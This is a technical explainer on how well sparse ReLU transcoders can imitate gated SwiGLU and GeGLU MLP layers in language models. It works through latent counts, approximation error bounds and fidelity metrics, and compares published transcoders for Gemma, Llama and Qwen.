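# How well sparse ReLU transcoders approximate gated MLP layers (SwiGLU and GeGLU)

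## Gated MLP layers and the transcoders that replace them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's residual stream, which passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer processes each token separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. MLP layers hold most of a typical model's weights, and interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, have found them hard to analyze.

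### One projection or two

GPT-2 and other older models have the plain, ungated form of MLP layer:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{in}}$ expands a 768-dimensional input to 3,072 hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the input with one direction, applies $\phi$, and multiplies an output direction by the result.

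A gated MLP projects the input twice and multiplies:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for elementwise multiplication. For a single neuron, write $g$ for its gate value (its entry of $W_{\text{gate}}x$) and $u$ for its up value (its entry of $W_{\text{up}}x$). The neuron's activation is then $a = \sigma(g)\cdot u$. The choice of $\sigma$ gives the layer its name:

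| $\sigma(z)$ | Function | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$ | SiLU, also called Swish | SwiGLU (some papers write SiGLU) |
| $z \cdot \Phi(z)$, with $\Phi$ the normal cumulative distribution | GELU | GeGLU |
| $\max(0, z)$ | ReLU | ReGLU |
| $z$ | none | bilinear |

SiLU and GELU are both close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when it is large and negative. A gated neuron's activation is therefore close to $g \cdot u$ when the gate is open and close to zero when it is closed. For example, a GeGLU neuron with $u = 3$ has an activation of about 5.9 at $g = 2$ and about $-0.14$ at $g = -2$. If $g$ stays at 2 and $u$ changes to $-3$, the activation becomes about $-5.9$. A gated neuron can thus add a large positive or negative multiple of its output direction, whereas a GPT-2 neuron can't add a large negative multiple because GELU never falls below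 about $-0.17$.

Gated MLP layers spread because they improved performance. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the MLP layers of a 12-layer encoder-decoder model with several gated variants. Gated layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. After 524,288 training steps, held-out log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.633 with GeGLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. The bilinear layer, which multiplies without any $\sigma$, achieved about two-thirds of GeGLU's improvement over ReLU, at 1.648. Each figure comes from a single full-length run, and shorter repeat runs varied by up to 0.010, so the difference between GeGLU and SwiGLU is too small to rank them. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement.

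Google's open models use the GELU version. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports an approximated GeGLU, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists GeGLU for Gemma 3 and for the mixture-of-experts model in the Gemma 4 family, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The same paper lists SwiGLU for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5. Excluding mixture-of-experts models, its listed hidden widths range from 6,144 neurons per layer in Qwen 3 1.7B to 21,504 in Gemma 3 27B, with Llama 3.1 8B at 14,336. Among the newest releases, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a SwiGLU layer with 19,968 neurons on a 6,656-dimensional residual stream.

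### What a transcoder is

Individual neurons make poor units of explanation, at least at first sight, because many of them respond to unrelated things. The usual answer is to train a second network whose units are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide, sparse network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector from itself. A transcoder has nearly the same architecture and a different target: it takes the MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

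$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent with an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and a nonnegative activation. Training keeps the language model frozen, runs it over a large body of text, and fits the transcoder to the layer's recorded inputs and outputs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that this is a harder optimisation problem than training an SAE. An SAE reconstructs its own input, so it only needs to find a sparse code for it, while a transcoder has to learn the layer's nonlinear map.

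Without some pressure towards sparsity, a wide transcoder would switch on thousands of latents per token and explain nothing. Dunefsky and colleagues add an L1 penalty to the squared error, in other words a cost proportional to the sum of the activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The trouble with L1 is that it charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence, so training shrinks every activation. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid this in SAEs with the JumpReLU function. It gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$, leaves the value alone above the threshold and sets it to zero below:

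$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta)$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Their penalty then counts active latents directly. A count gives no gradient for adjusting the threshold, so they substitute an approximate gradient in a narrow window around $\theta$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty altogether: their TopK function keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest. Both methods carry over to transcoders unchanged.

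Suppose four latents have values 3.0, 0.8, 0.3 and $-1.2$ before the nonlinearity, and that the 0.3 is noise. A plain ReLU keeps the noise. Lowering every bias by 0.3 removes it but also shrinks the real signals to 2.7 and 0.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the noise and leaves 3.0 and 0.8 unchanged, and so does TopK with $k = 2$. TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes the total number of active latents across each training batch, so the number can vary by token, and uses a fixed threshold after training.

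The transcoders released for gated models are much wider than the layers they approximate. The figures below come from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who measured activity at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The last column is calculated by division.

| Model | Gate | Neurons | Transcoder latents | Active latents per token | Latents per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | GeGLU | 10,240 | 262k | 47 or 154 (two versions) | 26 |
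| Gemma 3 27B | GeGLU | 21,504 | 262k | 41 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 4B | SwiGLU | 9,728 | 164k | 35 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SwiGLU | 14,336 | 131k | 53 | 9 |

Sources disagree on the activation function of the Qwen 3 transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski list it as JumpReLU, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it as ReLU.

### Why replace the layer at all

An SAE on the residual stream can find interpretable directions, but it can't provide a general account of how the MLP turns one set of directions into another. Tracing a direction before the layer to a direction after it requires going through thousands of neurons, and the strength of the link changes with the input. Gating makes this dependence worse because a gated neuron's response to a small change in the input along some direction depends on the current values of both $g$ and $u$. The same change may raise the neuron's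 activation on one token and lower it on the next.

A transcoder's links are simpler. Suppose latent $i$ in an early layer has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. It adds the vector $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. A latent $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the residual stream with its encoder direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is therefore

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

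Only $z_i$ depends on the text, because $d_i \cdot e_j$ is computed from the weights alone. The same calculation works with token embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of the encoder direction of one latent in GPT-2 small's first layer with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and the top scores went to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". They could tell that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames without running the model on any text.

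The formula covers only the direct path, and attention heads need a separate calculation. Models also normalise the residual stream before each sublayer reads it, and Gemma 2 normalises both before and after each sublayer (see the block diagram in *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The fixed number $d_i \cdot e_j$ is therefore exact only up to a scale factor that varies with the input. Most importantly, $d_i \cdot e_j$ describes the transcoder, and it describes the language model only to the extent that the transcoder computes what the MLP computes.

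Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on GPT-2 small and on two Pythia models of 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. All three models have ungated MLPs, in which each neuron, like each transcoder latent, depends on the input through one direction. A gated neuron multiplies two values, each computed from the input along its own direction. Because ReLU latents are piecewise linear, a transcoder needs several of them to approximate this product.

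### How researchers measure the fit

Four metrics recur. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error of the predicted layer output divided by the squared error of always predicting the average output, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the average. The other two compare the model's next-token predictions before and after the transcoder replaces the real layer. The cross-entropy increase is the rise in the model's loss on the actual next token, and the KL divergence measures how far the whole next-token distribution moves from the original model's.

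As a made-up example, suppose a layer with a one-dimensional output produces 4, 0, 0 and $-4$ on four tokens, and a transcoder predicts 3, 0, 1 and $-4$, with 2, 1, 3 and 2 latents active. L0 is 2. The squared errors add up to 2 and the trivial predictor's add up to 32, so the FVU is about 0.06. Suppose also that the original model gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and that these become 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 with the transcoder in place. The KL divergence is about 0.05 nats (the natural-logarithm unit). If the text continues with the first word, cross-entropy goes up by 0.22. If it continues with the second, cross-entropy goes *down* by 0.47, and the replacement looks like an improvement even though its predictions differ from the original model's. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't count such a difference as an improvement, which is a reason to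 prefer it when the aim is fidelity to the model.

Each of these metrics can mislead when read alone. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that a fairly large error in a single MLP layer's output raises the loss only slightly, because that output is usually a small part of the residual stream. A small increase in cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder has captured the layer. Another common metric, the share of loss recovered relative to zeroing the activations, can make a large degradation look small. When Gao and colleagues inserted a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4's residual stream, it scored 98.2% on this metric, but GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of its compute. FVU and KL can also rank replacements differently. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement from the layer's own neurons that had better KL but worse FVU than transcoders.

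### Four views of the problem

Researchers have given four kinds of answer to the question of how well a sparse sum of fixed output directions, each scaled by one rectified projection, can approximate a layer that multiplies projections of its input. The most favourable is that transcoders approximate the layer well enough, especially with an added linear path from input to output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, recommends that the field move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders with this path. A more sceptical view is that latents with fixed output directions are the wrong form for a gated layer, because the layer's response to one part of its input depends on the rest, so the replacement's units should also have outputs that vary with the input. Shabalin has since argued, with Piotrowski, that many of the important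 latents in late layers are copies of individual neurons, and that gated neurons, once split into a positive and a negative half, are a stronger basis for analysis than researchers had assumed. The fourth view is that one should remove the activation function $\sigma$ and read the products straight from the weights, because the output of a bilinear layer along any chosen direction is exactly a quadratic function of the input.

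These views differ on two factual questions. The first is whether gating causes the reconstruction error of transcoders on Gemma and Llama, or whether width, training or normalisation would produce it anyway. The second is whether an analysis that is exact for bilinear layers still holds for SwiGLU and GeGLU, where the gate is only approximately linear, and only when it is open.

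## How many ReLU latents it takes to imitate one gated neuron

Gating can explain a transcoder's error only if products are hard to approximate with ReLU latents. For a single neuron, we can work out how hard with arithmetic. Take a neuron with gate value $g$, up value $u$ and output direction $w$ (its column of $W_{\text{down}}$), which adds $\sigma(g)\,u\,w$ to the layer's output. A transcoder has to approximate this vector with latents of the form $\text{ReLU}(e \cdot x + b)$, each multiplying a fixed decoder direction. The cases below need between two and a hundred latents, depending on how $g$ and $u$ vary on real text and how much error is tolerable.

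The calculations treat $\sigma$ as a ReLU, so an open gate has $\sigma(g) = g$ and a closed gate has $\sigma(g) = 0$. SiLU differs from ReLU by at most 0.28 and GELU by at most 0.17, so this simplification changes an activation by at most $0.28\,|u|$, which is small compared with a strong activation $g \cdot u$.

### Two latents for the sign

A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, but a latent's activation can't go below zero. A latent with decoder $w$ can therefore only push the output in the direction of $w$. Pushing it in the opposite direction takes a second latent with decoder $-w$, so imitating one gated neuron takes at least two latents.

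In principle, the transcoder's decoder bias lets a single latent represent both positive and negative outputs. If the bias is $-5w$ and the latent ranges from 0 to 10, the sum covers everything from $-5w$ to $5w$. But the neuron is near zero on most tokens, and on those the latent would have to be about 5 to cancel the bias. The latent would then be active on almost every token, which defeats the purpose of a sparse code.

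Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations in real neurons nearly always come with an open gate, and that $u$ is positive in about half of these activations and negative in the rest.

A skip transcoder's linear path has no sign restriction, but it can only represent the part of the neuron that is linear in the input. If $g$ stays close to some constant $g_0$, the neuron is close to $g_0 \cdot u$, and the linear path approximates it without any latents. The further $g$ moves from $g_0$, the larger the remainder the latents have to approximate.

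### What a pair of latents gets wrong

The obvious pair is $\text{ReLU}(g+u)$ with decoder $w$ and $\text{ReLU}(g-u)$ with decoder $-w$. Some values:

| $g$ | $u$ | Neuron | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The pair has the right sign in every row and switches off when the gate is firmly closed. Its size is wrong. Whenever $g$ is larger than $|u|$, both latents are on and their difference is $(g+u)-(g-u) = 2u$, with no $g$ left in it. Raising $g$ from 2 to 4 doubles the neuron's activation and does nothing to the pair. (Put as a derivative, the pair responds to $u$ with a fixed slope of 2 where the neuron's slope is $g$, and the sceptical view of transcoders builds on that difference.)

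Neither rescaling the two latents nor adding more of the same kind helps. When the input is scaled up by a factor of $t$, $g$ and $u$ both grow by $t$, so an open neuron's activation grows by $t^2$. A ReLU latent without a bias, or any sum of such latents, grows by $t$. In *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2026) use the same mismatch in the opposite direction to show that no single SwiGLU neuron without biases can exactly reproduce an ungated GELU neuron. They limit the formal claim to single neurons because they don't rule out that differences cancel across a whole layer.

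Biases are what let ReLU latents bend upwards. Give several latents the same encoder direction but different thresholds, and each one that switches on makes the total steeper. For example,

$$\text{ReLU}(t) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(t-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(t-2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(t-3)$$

equals 1, 4, 9 and 16 at $t = 1, 2, 3, 4$, exactly $t^2$. Past the last threshold it carries on in a straight line, so at $t = 10$ it gives 58 instead of 100. Any finite set of latents has this problem, and can only match a product over a bounded range.

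The bounded range matters less in practice because Gemma, Llama and Qwen models apply RMSNorm before each MLP layer. RMSNorm divides the residual stream by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so doubling the whole residual stream leaves the layer's input unchanged. The amount of the normalized input that lies along the neuron's gate and up directions still varies from token to token, and the neuron's output grows quadratically with that amount.

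### Twenty latents for one percent

How many thresholds does an accurate copy need? Start with a bilinear neuron, which computes $g \cdot u$ for every $g$. The product is a difference of two squares:

$$g u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

Each square depends on one projection of the input, and one projection is what a latent can read. (When the gate and up rows have equal length, these sum and difference directions are also the eigenvectors of the product, where the analysis of bilinear layers begins.)

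Suppose $|g|$ and $|u|$ never exceed $M$. Then $g+u$ and $g-u$ both lie between $-2M$ and $2M$. Divide that range into $n$ equal pieces of width $h = 4M/n$, and replace the parabola on each piece with the straight chord between its endpoints. On a piece from $p$ to $p+h$, the chord lies above $x^2$ by $(x-p)(p+h-x)$, which is largest in the middle, at $h^2/4$. So each square is off by at most

$$\frac{h^2}{4} = \frac{4M^2}{n^2}$$

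and the factor of ¼ in the identity turns this into $M^2/n^2$. The chord never falls below the parabola, so both errors have the same sign, and subtracting one from the other can't produce anything larger than $M^2/n^2$. With 10 pieces per square, the error is at most 1% of $M^2$, the largest product in the range.

If $n$ is even, the square of $s = g+u$ uses the latents $\text{ReLU}(s)$, $\text{ReLU}(s-h)$, $\text{ReLU}(s-2h)$ and so on for positive $s$, plus a mirror-image set for negative $s$. That makes $n$ latents per square and $2n$ for the neuron. At 1% error the neuron needs 20 latents, ten with decoders along $w$ and ten along $-w$.

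With $M = 1$ the pieces are 0.4 wide. Suppose $g = 0.9$ and $u = 0.5$, so that the sum is 1.4 and the difference is 0.4. The chords give 2.00 for $1.4^2$, whose true value is 1.96, and exactly 0.16 for $0.4^2$. The copy therefore outputs $(2.00 - 0.16)/4 = 0.46$, while the true product is 0.45. The error of 0.01 equals the bound.

The copy's error is 1% of the *largest* product, so small products can be badly wrong. At $g = u = 0.1$, the copy outputs 0.02 and the neuron outputs 0.01. The copy also uses many active latents. At $g = 1$ and $u = 0$, the sum and the difference are both 1, three latents are active for each, and their contributions cancel to exactly zero. The transcoder therefore uses six active latents, the most this copy ever needs at once, when the neuron outputs zero.

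The bound agrees with published approximation results. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) gives the error of interpolating $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with $2^m$ equal pieces as $2^{-2m-2}$, or $1/(4n^2)$ for $n$ pieces. Stretching the interval to length $4M$ and dividing by 4 gives $M^2/n^2$ again. *Neural Networks in Numerical Analysis and Approximation Theory* (2024) uses the same difference of squares and states a bound that works out to $2M^2/n^2$. This bound is twice as large because it adds the errors from the two squares, even though they partly cancel.

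Could a cleverer set of latents get by with far fewer? There is a simple floor. Along the line $g = u = t$ the product is $t^2$, and each latent can put at most one bend (or, for JumpReLU, one jump) into the transcoder's output along that line. With $N$ latents there are at most $N+1$ straight pieces across a range of $2M$, so at least one has length $2M/(N+1)$ or more. The best straight line on a piece of length $\ell$ still misses the parabola by $\ell^2/8$ somewhere. The error is therefore at least

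$$\frac{M^2}{2(N+1)^2}$$

and an error of 1% needs at least seven latents. A linear skip path doesn't lower the floor, because it adds no bends. (TopK is an exception to the argument as stated, since whether a latent is on also depends on the other latents.)

So imitating a bilinear neuron to within 1% error takes somewhere between 7 and 20 latents. Both ends of that range grow at the same rate, with a hundred times less error taking about ten times as many latents. Yarotsky proves more generally that the number of units a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs to approximate any smooth nonlinear function to within $\varepsilon$ grows at least like $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$.

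Deeper networks don't have this limitation. Yarotsky builds a ReLU network that approximates multiplication and whose size grows only like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, by composing a sawtooth function with itself. Each composition doubles the number of teeth, so a few layers can make as many bends as a very wide single layer. A transcoder has only one hidden layer so that the connections between its latents and others can be read from the weights.

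A network with a curved activation function can also multiply using few units. *Do Efficient Transformers Really Save Computation?* (Yang, Ackermann et al., 2024) restates a 2023 result by Feng and colleagues that four GELU units in one hidden layer can multiply two bounded numbers to any accuracy. This works because $\text{GELU}(x) + \text{GELU}(-x)$ is close to $0.8x^2$ for small $x$ (within 0.5% at $x = 0.1$), so two units make a square and four make a product, as long as the network shrinks its inputs and magnifies its outputs. But all four units must be active on every input, whereas sparse latents should be off nearly all the time. A product takes many units when a network has only one hidden layer and its units are linear when on and zero when off.

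### What the closed gate adds

A SwiGLU or GeGLU neuron isn't bilinear, because it shuts off when $g$ is negative. The twenty latents approximate it badly there. At $g = -M$ and $u = M$ they output $-M^2$, the most negative value in the range, while the real neuron outputs roughly zero.

Dropping the ten mirror-image latents fixes part of this. The remaining latents approximate $\frac{1}{4}\left[\text{ReLU}(g+u)^2 - \text{ReLU}(g-u)^2\right]$, which is correct whenever $|g|$ is larger than $|u|$, whether the gate is open or closed. It is wrong when $|u|$ is larger. At $g = 0$ and $u = M$, for example, only the first term is nonzero, so the result is $M^2/4$ instead of zero. Adding more thresholds doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the directions that the latents read.

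The neuron's output can be drawn as a surface over the plane of $g$ and $u$. A ReLU latent folds the surface along a straight line, equally sharply along its whole length. The closed gate folds the neuron's surface along the line $g = 0$, but the sharpness of that fold is proportional to $u$, so it is strong at large $u$, absent at $u = 0$, and reversed for negative $u$. No finite set of ReLU folds reproduces it exactly. An approximation has to add many weak folds at slightly different angles, so a precise copy of a gated neuron needs latents in more directions than the two that suffice for a bilinear neuron.

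A rough copy is much cheaper, and thresholds help it a good deal. Take these two latents:

$$0.8M\,\text{ReLU}(g+u-0.8M) \text{ along } w, \qquad 0.8M\,\text{ReLU}(g-u-0.8M) \text{ along } -w$$

Over the whole range, including when the gate is closed, the two latents' combined output is never off by more than 16% of $M^2$. When the gate is open and only the first latent is on, the neuron and the copy differ by exactly $(g-0.8M)(u-0.8M)$. This is at most 4% of $M^2$ when both values lie between $0.6M$ and $M$, so the copy is fairly accurate for strong activations. The largest errors occur at moderate values, such as $g = u = 0.4M$, where the neuron outputs $0.16M^2$ and both latents are off, and when the gate is closed and the up value is large.

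This threshold pair resembles the latents that trained transcoders use to copy neurons. In a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski matched latents to individual neurons in layer 22 by comparing their weights. A matched neuron had a median of 2 latents and a mean of 2.5, with one for each sign and occasionally a second copy. If the transcoder had tracked the curvature by stacking latents with different thresholds, those latents would all have shared the neuron's two directions and been included in the count.

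### When the product is free

None of this expense arises if the features being multiplied are simply on or off. Let $p$ and $q$ each be 0 or 1. Then

$$\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1) = p\,q$$

exactly, since the sum exceeds 1 only when both are on. One latent does the whole multiplication. At $p = q = 0.5$ it fails, giving 0 where the product is 0.25, and that is its largest error anywhere between 0 and 1.

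The formula actually asks for less than two on/off features. If $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, it is correct for every $p$ between 0 and 1. The signed version is the one that matters for gating. Suppose the gate is either shut ($q = 0$) or open at one fixed level ($q = 1$), and $u$ takes any value between $-U$ and $U$. Then

$$q\,u = \text{ReLU}\big(u - U(1-q)\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(-u - U(1-q)\big)$$

holds exactly. With the gate shut, the term $-U$ keeps both latents off. With the gate open, one latent passes positive $u$ and the other negative $u$. A neuron whose gate works like a switch therefore costs the minimum of two latents, with at most one on at a time, and their encoders are mixtures of the neuron's gate and up directions, like the effective directions that Shabalin and Piotrowski measure in real neurons.

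The number of ReLU latents needed to imitate a gated neuron therefore depends on the distribution of $g$ on real text. If the gate clusters at "shut" and at one "open" level, a transcoder can copy the neuron exactly. If $g$ and $u$ both vary widely, the transcoder needs extra latents to approximate the neuron's curvature. The distribution of the neuron's activations isn't enough to tell which case is typical. In the Gemma 3 4B neuron that Shabalin and Piotrowski plot, activations peak sharply at zero and have heavy tails on both sides, but either case could produce this distribution. Finding out which is typical would require the joint distribution of $g$ and $u$ for many neurons.

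### Many features in one neuron

So far $g$ and $u$ have been just two numbers. Each is a projection of an input that contains many features at once, and language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Let $f_1, \ldots, f_{50}$ be the strengths of 50 features that feed both projections, so that $g = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$ and $u = \sum_j \beta_j f_j$. With the gate open, the product expands to

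$$g u = \sum_i \alpha_i \beta_i\, f_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} (\alpha_i \beta_j + \alpha_j \beta_i)\, f_i f_j$$

That is 50 squares and 1,225 pairs, or 1,275 distinct terms in one neuron.

The 1,275 terms don't increase the number of latents needed to copy the neuron. A latent that reads $g + u$ works the same way whatever features went into the sum, and the threshold pair is still two latents. The number of terms matters if each latent should represent something recognisable. A copy of the neuron is as hard to interpret as the neuron itself, while a latent for one term, such as "legal text" together with "the word *motion*", would mean something on its own. Far fewer terms are present on any one token. For example, 15 are nonzero if five of the 50 features are on.

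A layer can also compute something simpler than its neurons suggest. Suppose a bilinear neuron reads $p+q$ through both its gate and its up projection, and another reads $p-q$ through both and writes in the opposite direction. The sum of the two is

$$(p+q)^2 - (p-q)^2 = 4pq$$

Subtracting a neuron that computes $(p-q)^2$ from one that computes $(p+q)^2$ leaves $4pq$. If $p$ and $q$ are on/off features, a single latent, $4\,\text{ReLU}(p+q-1)$, replaces both neurons. Copying the neurons separately would take three latents, one for $(p+q)^2$ and two for $(p-q)^2$. Counting latents neuron by neuron therefore overstates how many are needed when a layer spreads a few interactions over many neurons. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone how common this is.

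### High thresholds and the lookup table

There is another way to deal with curvature, which is to avoid having to represent it. Near any point $(g_0, u_0)$ the product is almost linear:

$$g u = g_0 u + u_0 g - g_0 u_0 + (g - g_0)(u - u_0)$$

A single latent can supply the first three terms, and the last term is the error. If $g$ and $u$ both stay within $r$ of the centre, the error is at most $r^2$, which for $r = M/10$ is again 1% of $M^2$. Covering the square $[-M, M]^2$ takes 100 such patches, with one latent each. That is five times as many latents as the difference of squares needs, but only one has to be on at a time.

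A ReLU latent is on throughout a half-space, which doesn't look like a patch. Normalisation changes that. If RMSNorm's learned weights are all 1, every input to the layer has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. That is about 50 for Gemma 3 4B, with its 2,560 dimensions. The inputs lie on a sphere, and a half-space cuts a cap out of a sphere. A latent with a unit-length encoder and a threshold of 45 is on only for inputs within about 26 degrees of its encoder direction. (Learned weights other than 1 stretch the sphere without changing the argument.)

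JumpReLU suits this arrangement well because the latent's activation stays between 45 and 50 inside the cap, so it adds nearly the same vector every time, like an entry in a lookup table. With a plain ReLU and a bias of $-45$, the activation would instead fall from 5 at the centre to 0 at the edge. TopK has a similar effect to JumpReLU, because a latent is on only when few others fit the input better.

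In high dimensions, the cap can be small even when the threshold is far below the maximum. If inputs pointed in random directions, the chance that one exceeded a tenth of the maximum, a threshold of about 5, would be roughly one in five million. Real inputs concentrate around directions that the model uses, so real latents fire much more often.

Some trained latents look like table entries. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the single transcoder latent in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase. When they picked neurons instead, this was true for none of the phrases. The result depends on training, though. With their plain TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 2.6%.

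A lookup table covers only inputs that match its entries, each of which stores the layer's output for one kind of input. A cap fixes the whole input, not only the neuron's $g$ and $u$, so the same pair of values in two unrelated contexts may need two latents. An input that combines familiar features at unfamiliar strengths may fall outside every cap, and the table then has no output for it, whereas the real layer still computes its product. A transcoder built this way could have a low average error on ordinary text and still poorly predict how the layer responds when someone intervenes on its input.

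### Which budget runs out

A transcoder has two budgets, the total number of latents and the number that are on for each token. The copies described above spend them very differently:

| Copy of one neuron | Latents | On at once, at most | Largest error, as a share of $M^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate is a switch | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold pair | 2 | 2 | 16% |
| Two squares, 10 pieces each (bilinear neuron only) | 20 | 6 | 1% |
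| Lookup table with 100 patches (bilinear neuron, ideal patches) | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The Gemma 3 4B transcoder has 26 latents per neuron, in principle enough to copy every neuron in the layer at 20 latents each. But Shabalin and Piotrowski saw only about 175,000 of its 262,144 latents fire at all in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, which leaves 17 per neuron. That is still many more than the two latents that a matched neuron typically gets.

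The number of active latents is a much tighter limit. The same transcoder has about 47 latents active per token, one for every 218 neurons. The 20-latent copy needs six active latents per neuron, so 47 would cover only seven or eight neurons. With threshold pairs, 47 active latents cover at most 47 neurons, and a neuron with a wide-open gate and a small $u$ activates both of its latents to produce an output near zero. The sparsity penalty applies to each active latent, which strongly pushes training toward a 16% error with one latent rather than a 1% error with six.

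Forty-seven neurons may not be enough, because the rest seem to matter for reconstruction. The neuron-based replacement that Shabalin and Piotrowski built for Gemma 3 4B keeps only the largest activations on each token and adds a fitted linear map, and its FVU was worse than that of transcoders. The leftover variance must come at least partly from the dropped neurons, and a transcoder with a similar number of active latents can do better only by covering many neurons with one latent. A latent can do this when the neurons rise and fall together and its decoder points along the weighted sum of their output directions. Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has a quarter as many dimensions as there are neurons, so the neurons' outputs overlap in any case. But a shared latent still has only one direction and one slope, so it can't follow the separate products of the neurons it replaces.

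The narrow transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B has too few latents in total and too few active on each token. Its 32,768 latents for 14,336 neurons come to 2.3 each, enough for one pair per neuron but almost none for extra thresholds, phrases or feature pairs. About 52 are active per token. The wider version has 9 latents per neuron but still only 53 active per token, so widening the dictionary relieves only the shortage of total latents. For the wide transcoders that researchers mostly use on these models, the number of active latents is the tighter limit. Google's Gemma 3 4B release with more active latents raises the number to 154 per token at the same width, which would be enough to imitate about 25 neurons at 1% error, but every such increase gives whoever reads the transcoder more latents to explain on each token.

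## The case that sparse transcoders approximate gated layers well enough

Imitating a product to within 1% takes many ReLU latents only when both factors vary continuously over a wide range. People who favour transcoders expect real text to be easier, because features such as "this is legal text" are absent on most tokens, and when one is present its exact strength may matter little. If features are on/off and few occur together, a wide transcoder can copy a gated layer exactly.

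Let $p$ and $q$ each be 0 or 1, and take a gated neuron with $g = 1 + p - q$ and $u = 1 - p + q$. With a ReLU gate the neuron outputs 1 when $p$ and $q$ are equal and 0 when they differ. No single ReLU latent can do this. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the reason as a "parallelogram constraint". Before its ReLU, a latent's value is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so its values at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as its values at (0,1) and (1,0). If the latent is on for both matching cases, it must also be on for at least one of the others. Two latents with the same decoder direction are enough, though:

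$$\text{ReLU}(p+q-1) + \text{ReLU}(1-p-q)$$

At most one latent is on at a time. The construction extends to any number of on/off features by giving each combination its own latent. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, but if at most two or three features are on together, most combinations never occur and need no latent.

On this view, the error that remains in practice comes from rare combinations of features and from features that aren't quite on/off, and it should shrink as transcoders get wider and training improves. Researchers who accept this error get input-independent links between latents.

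### What fixed links make possible

Dunefsky and colleagues turned to transcoders in 2024 because of those links. In their example, a researcher has SAE latents on both sides of an MLP layer and finds that, on one prompt, a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would do the same on another prompt, or whether the Polish surname latent sometimes fires without affecting the later one.

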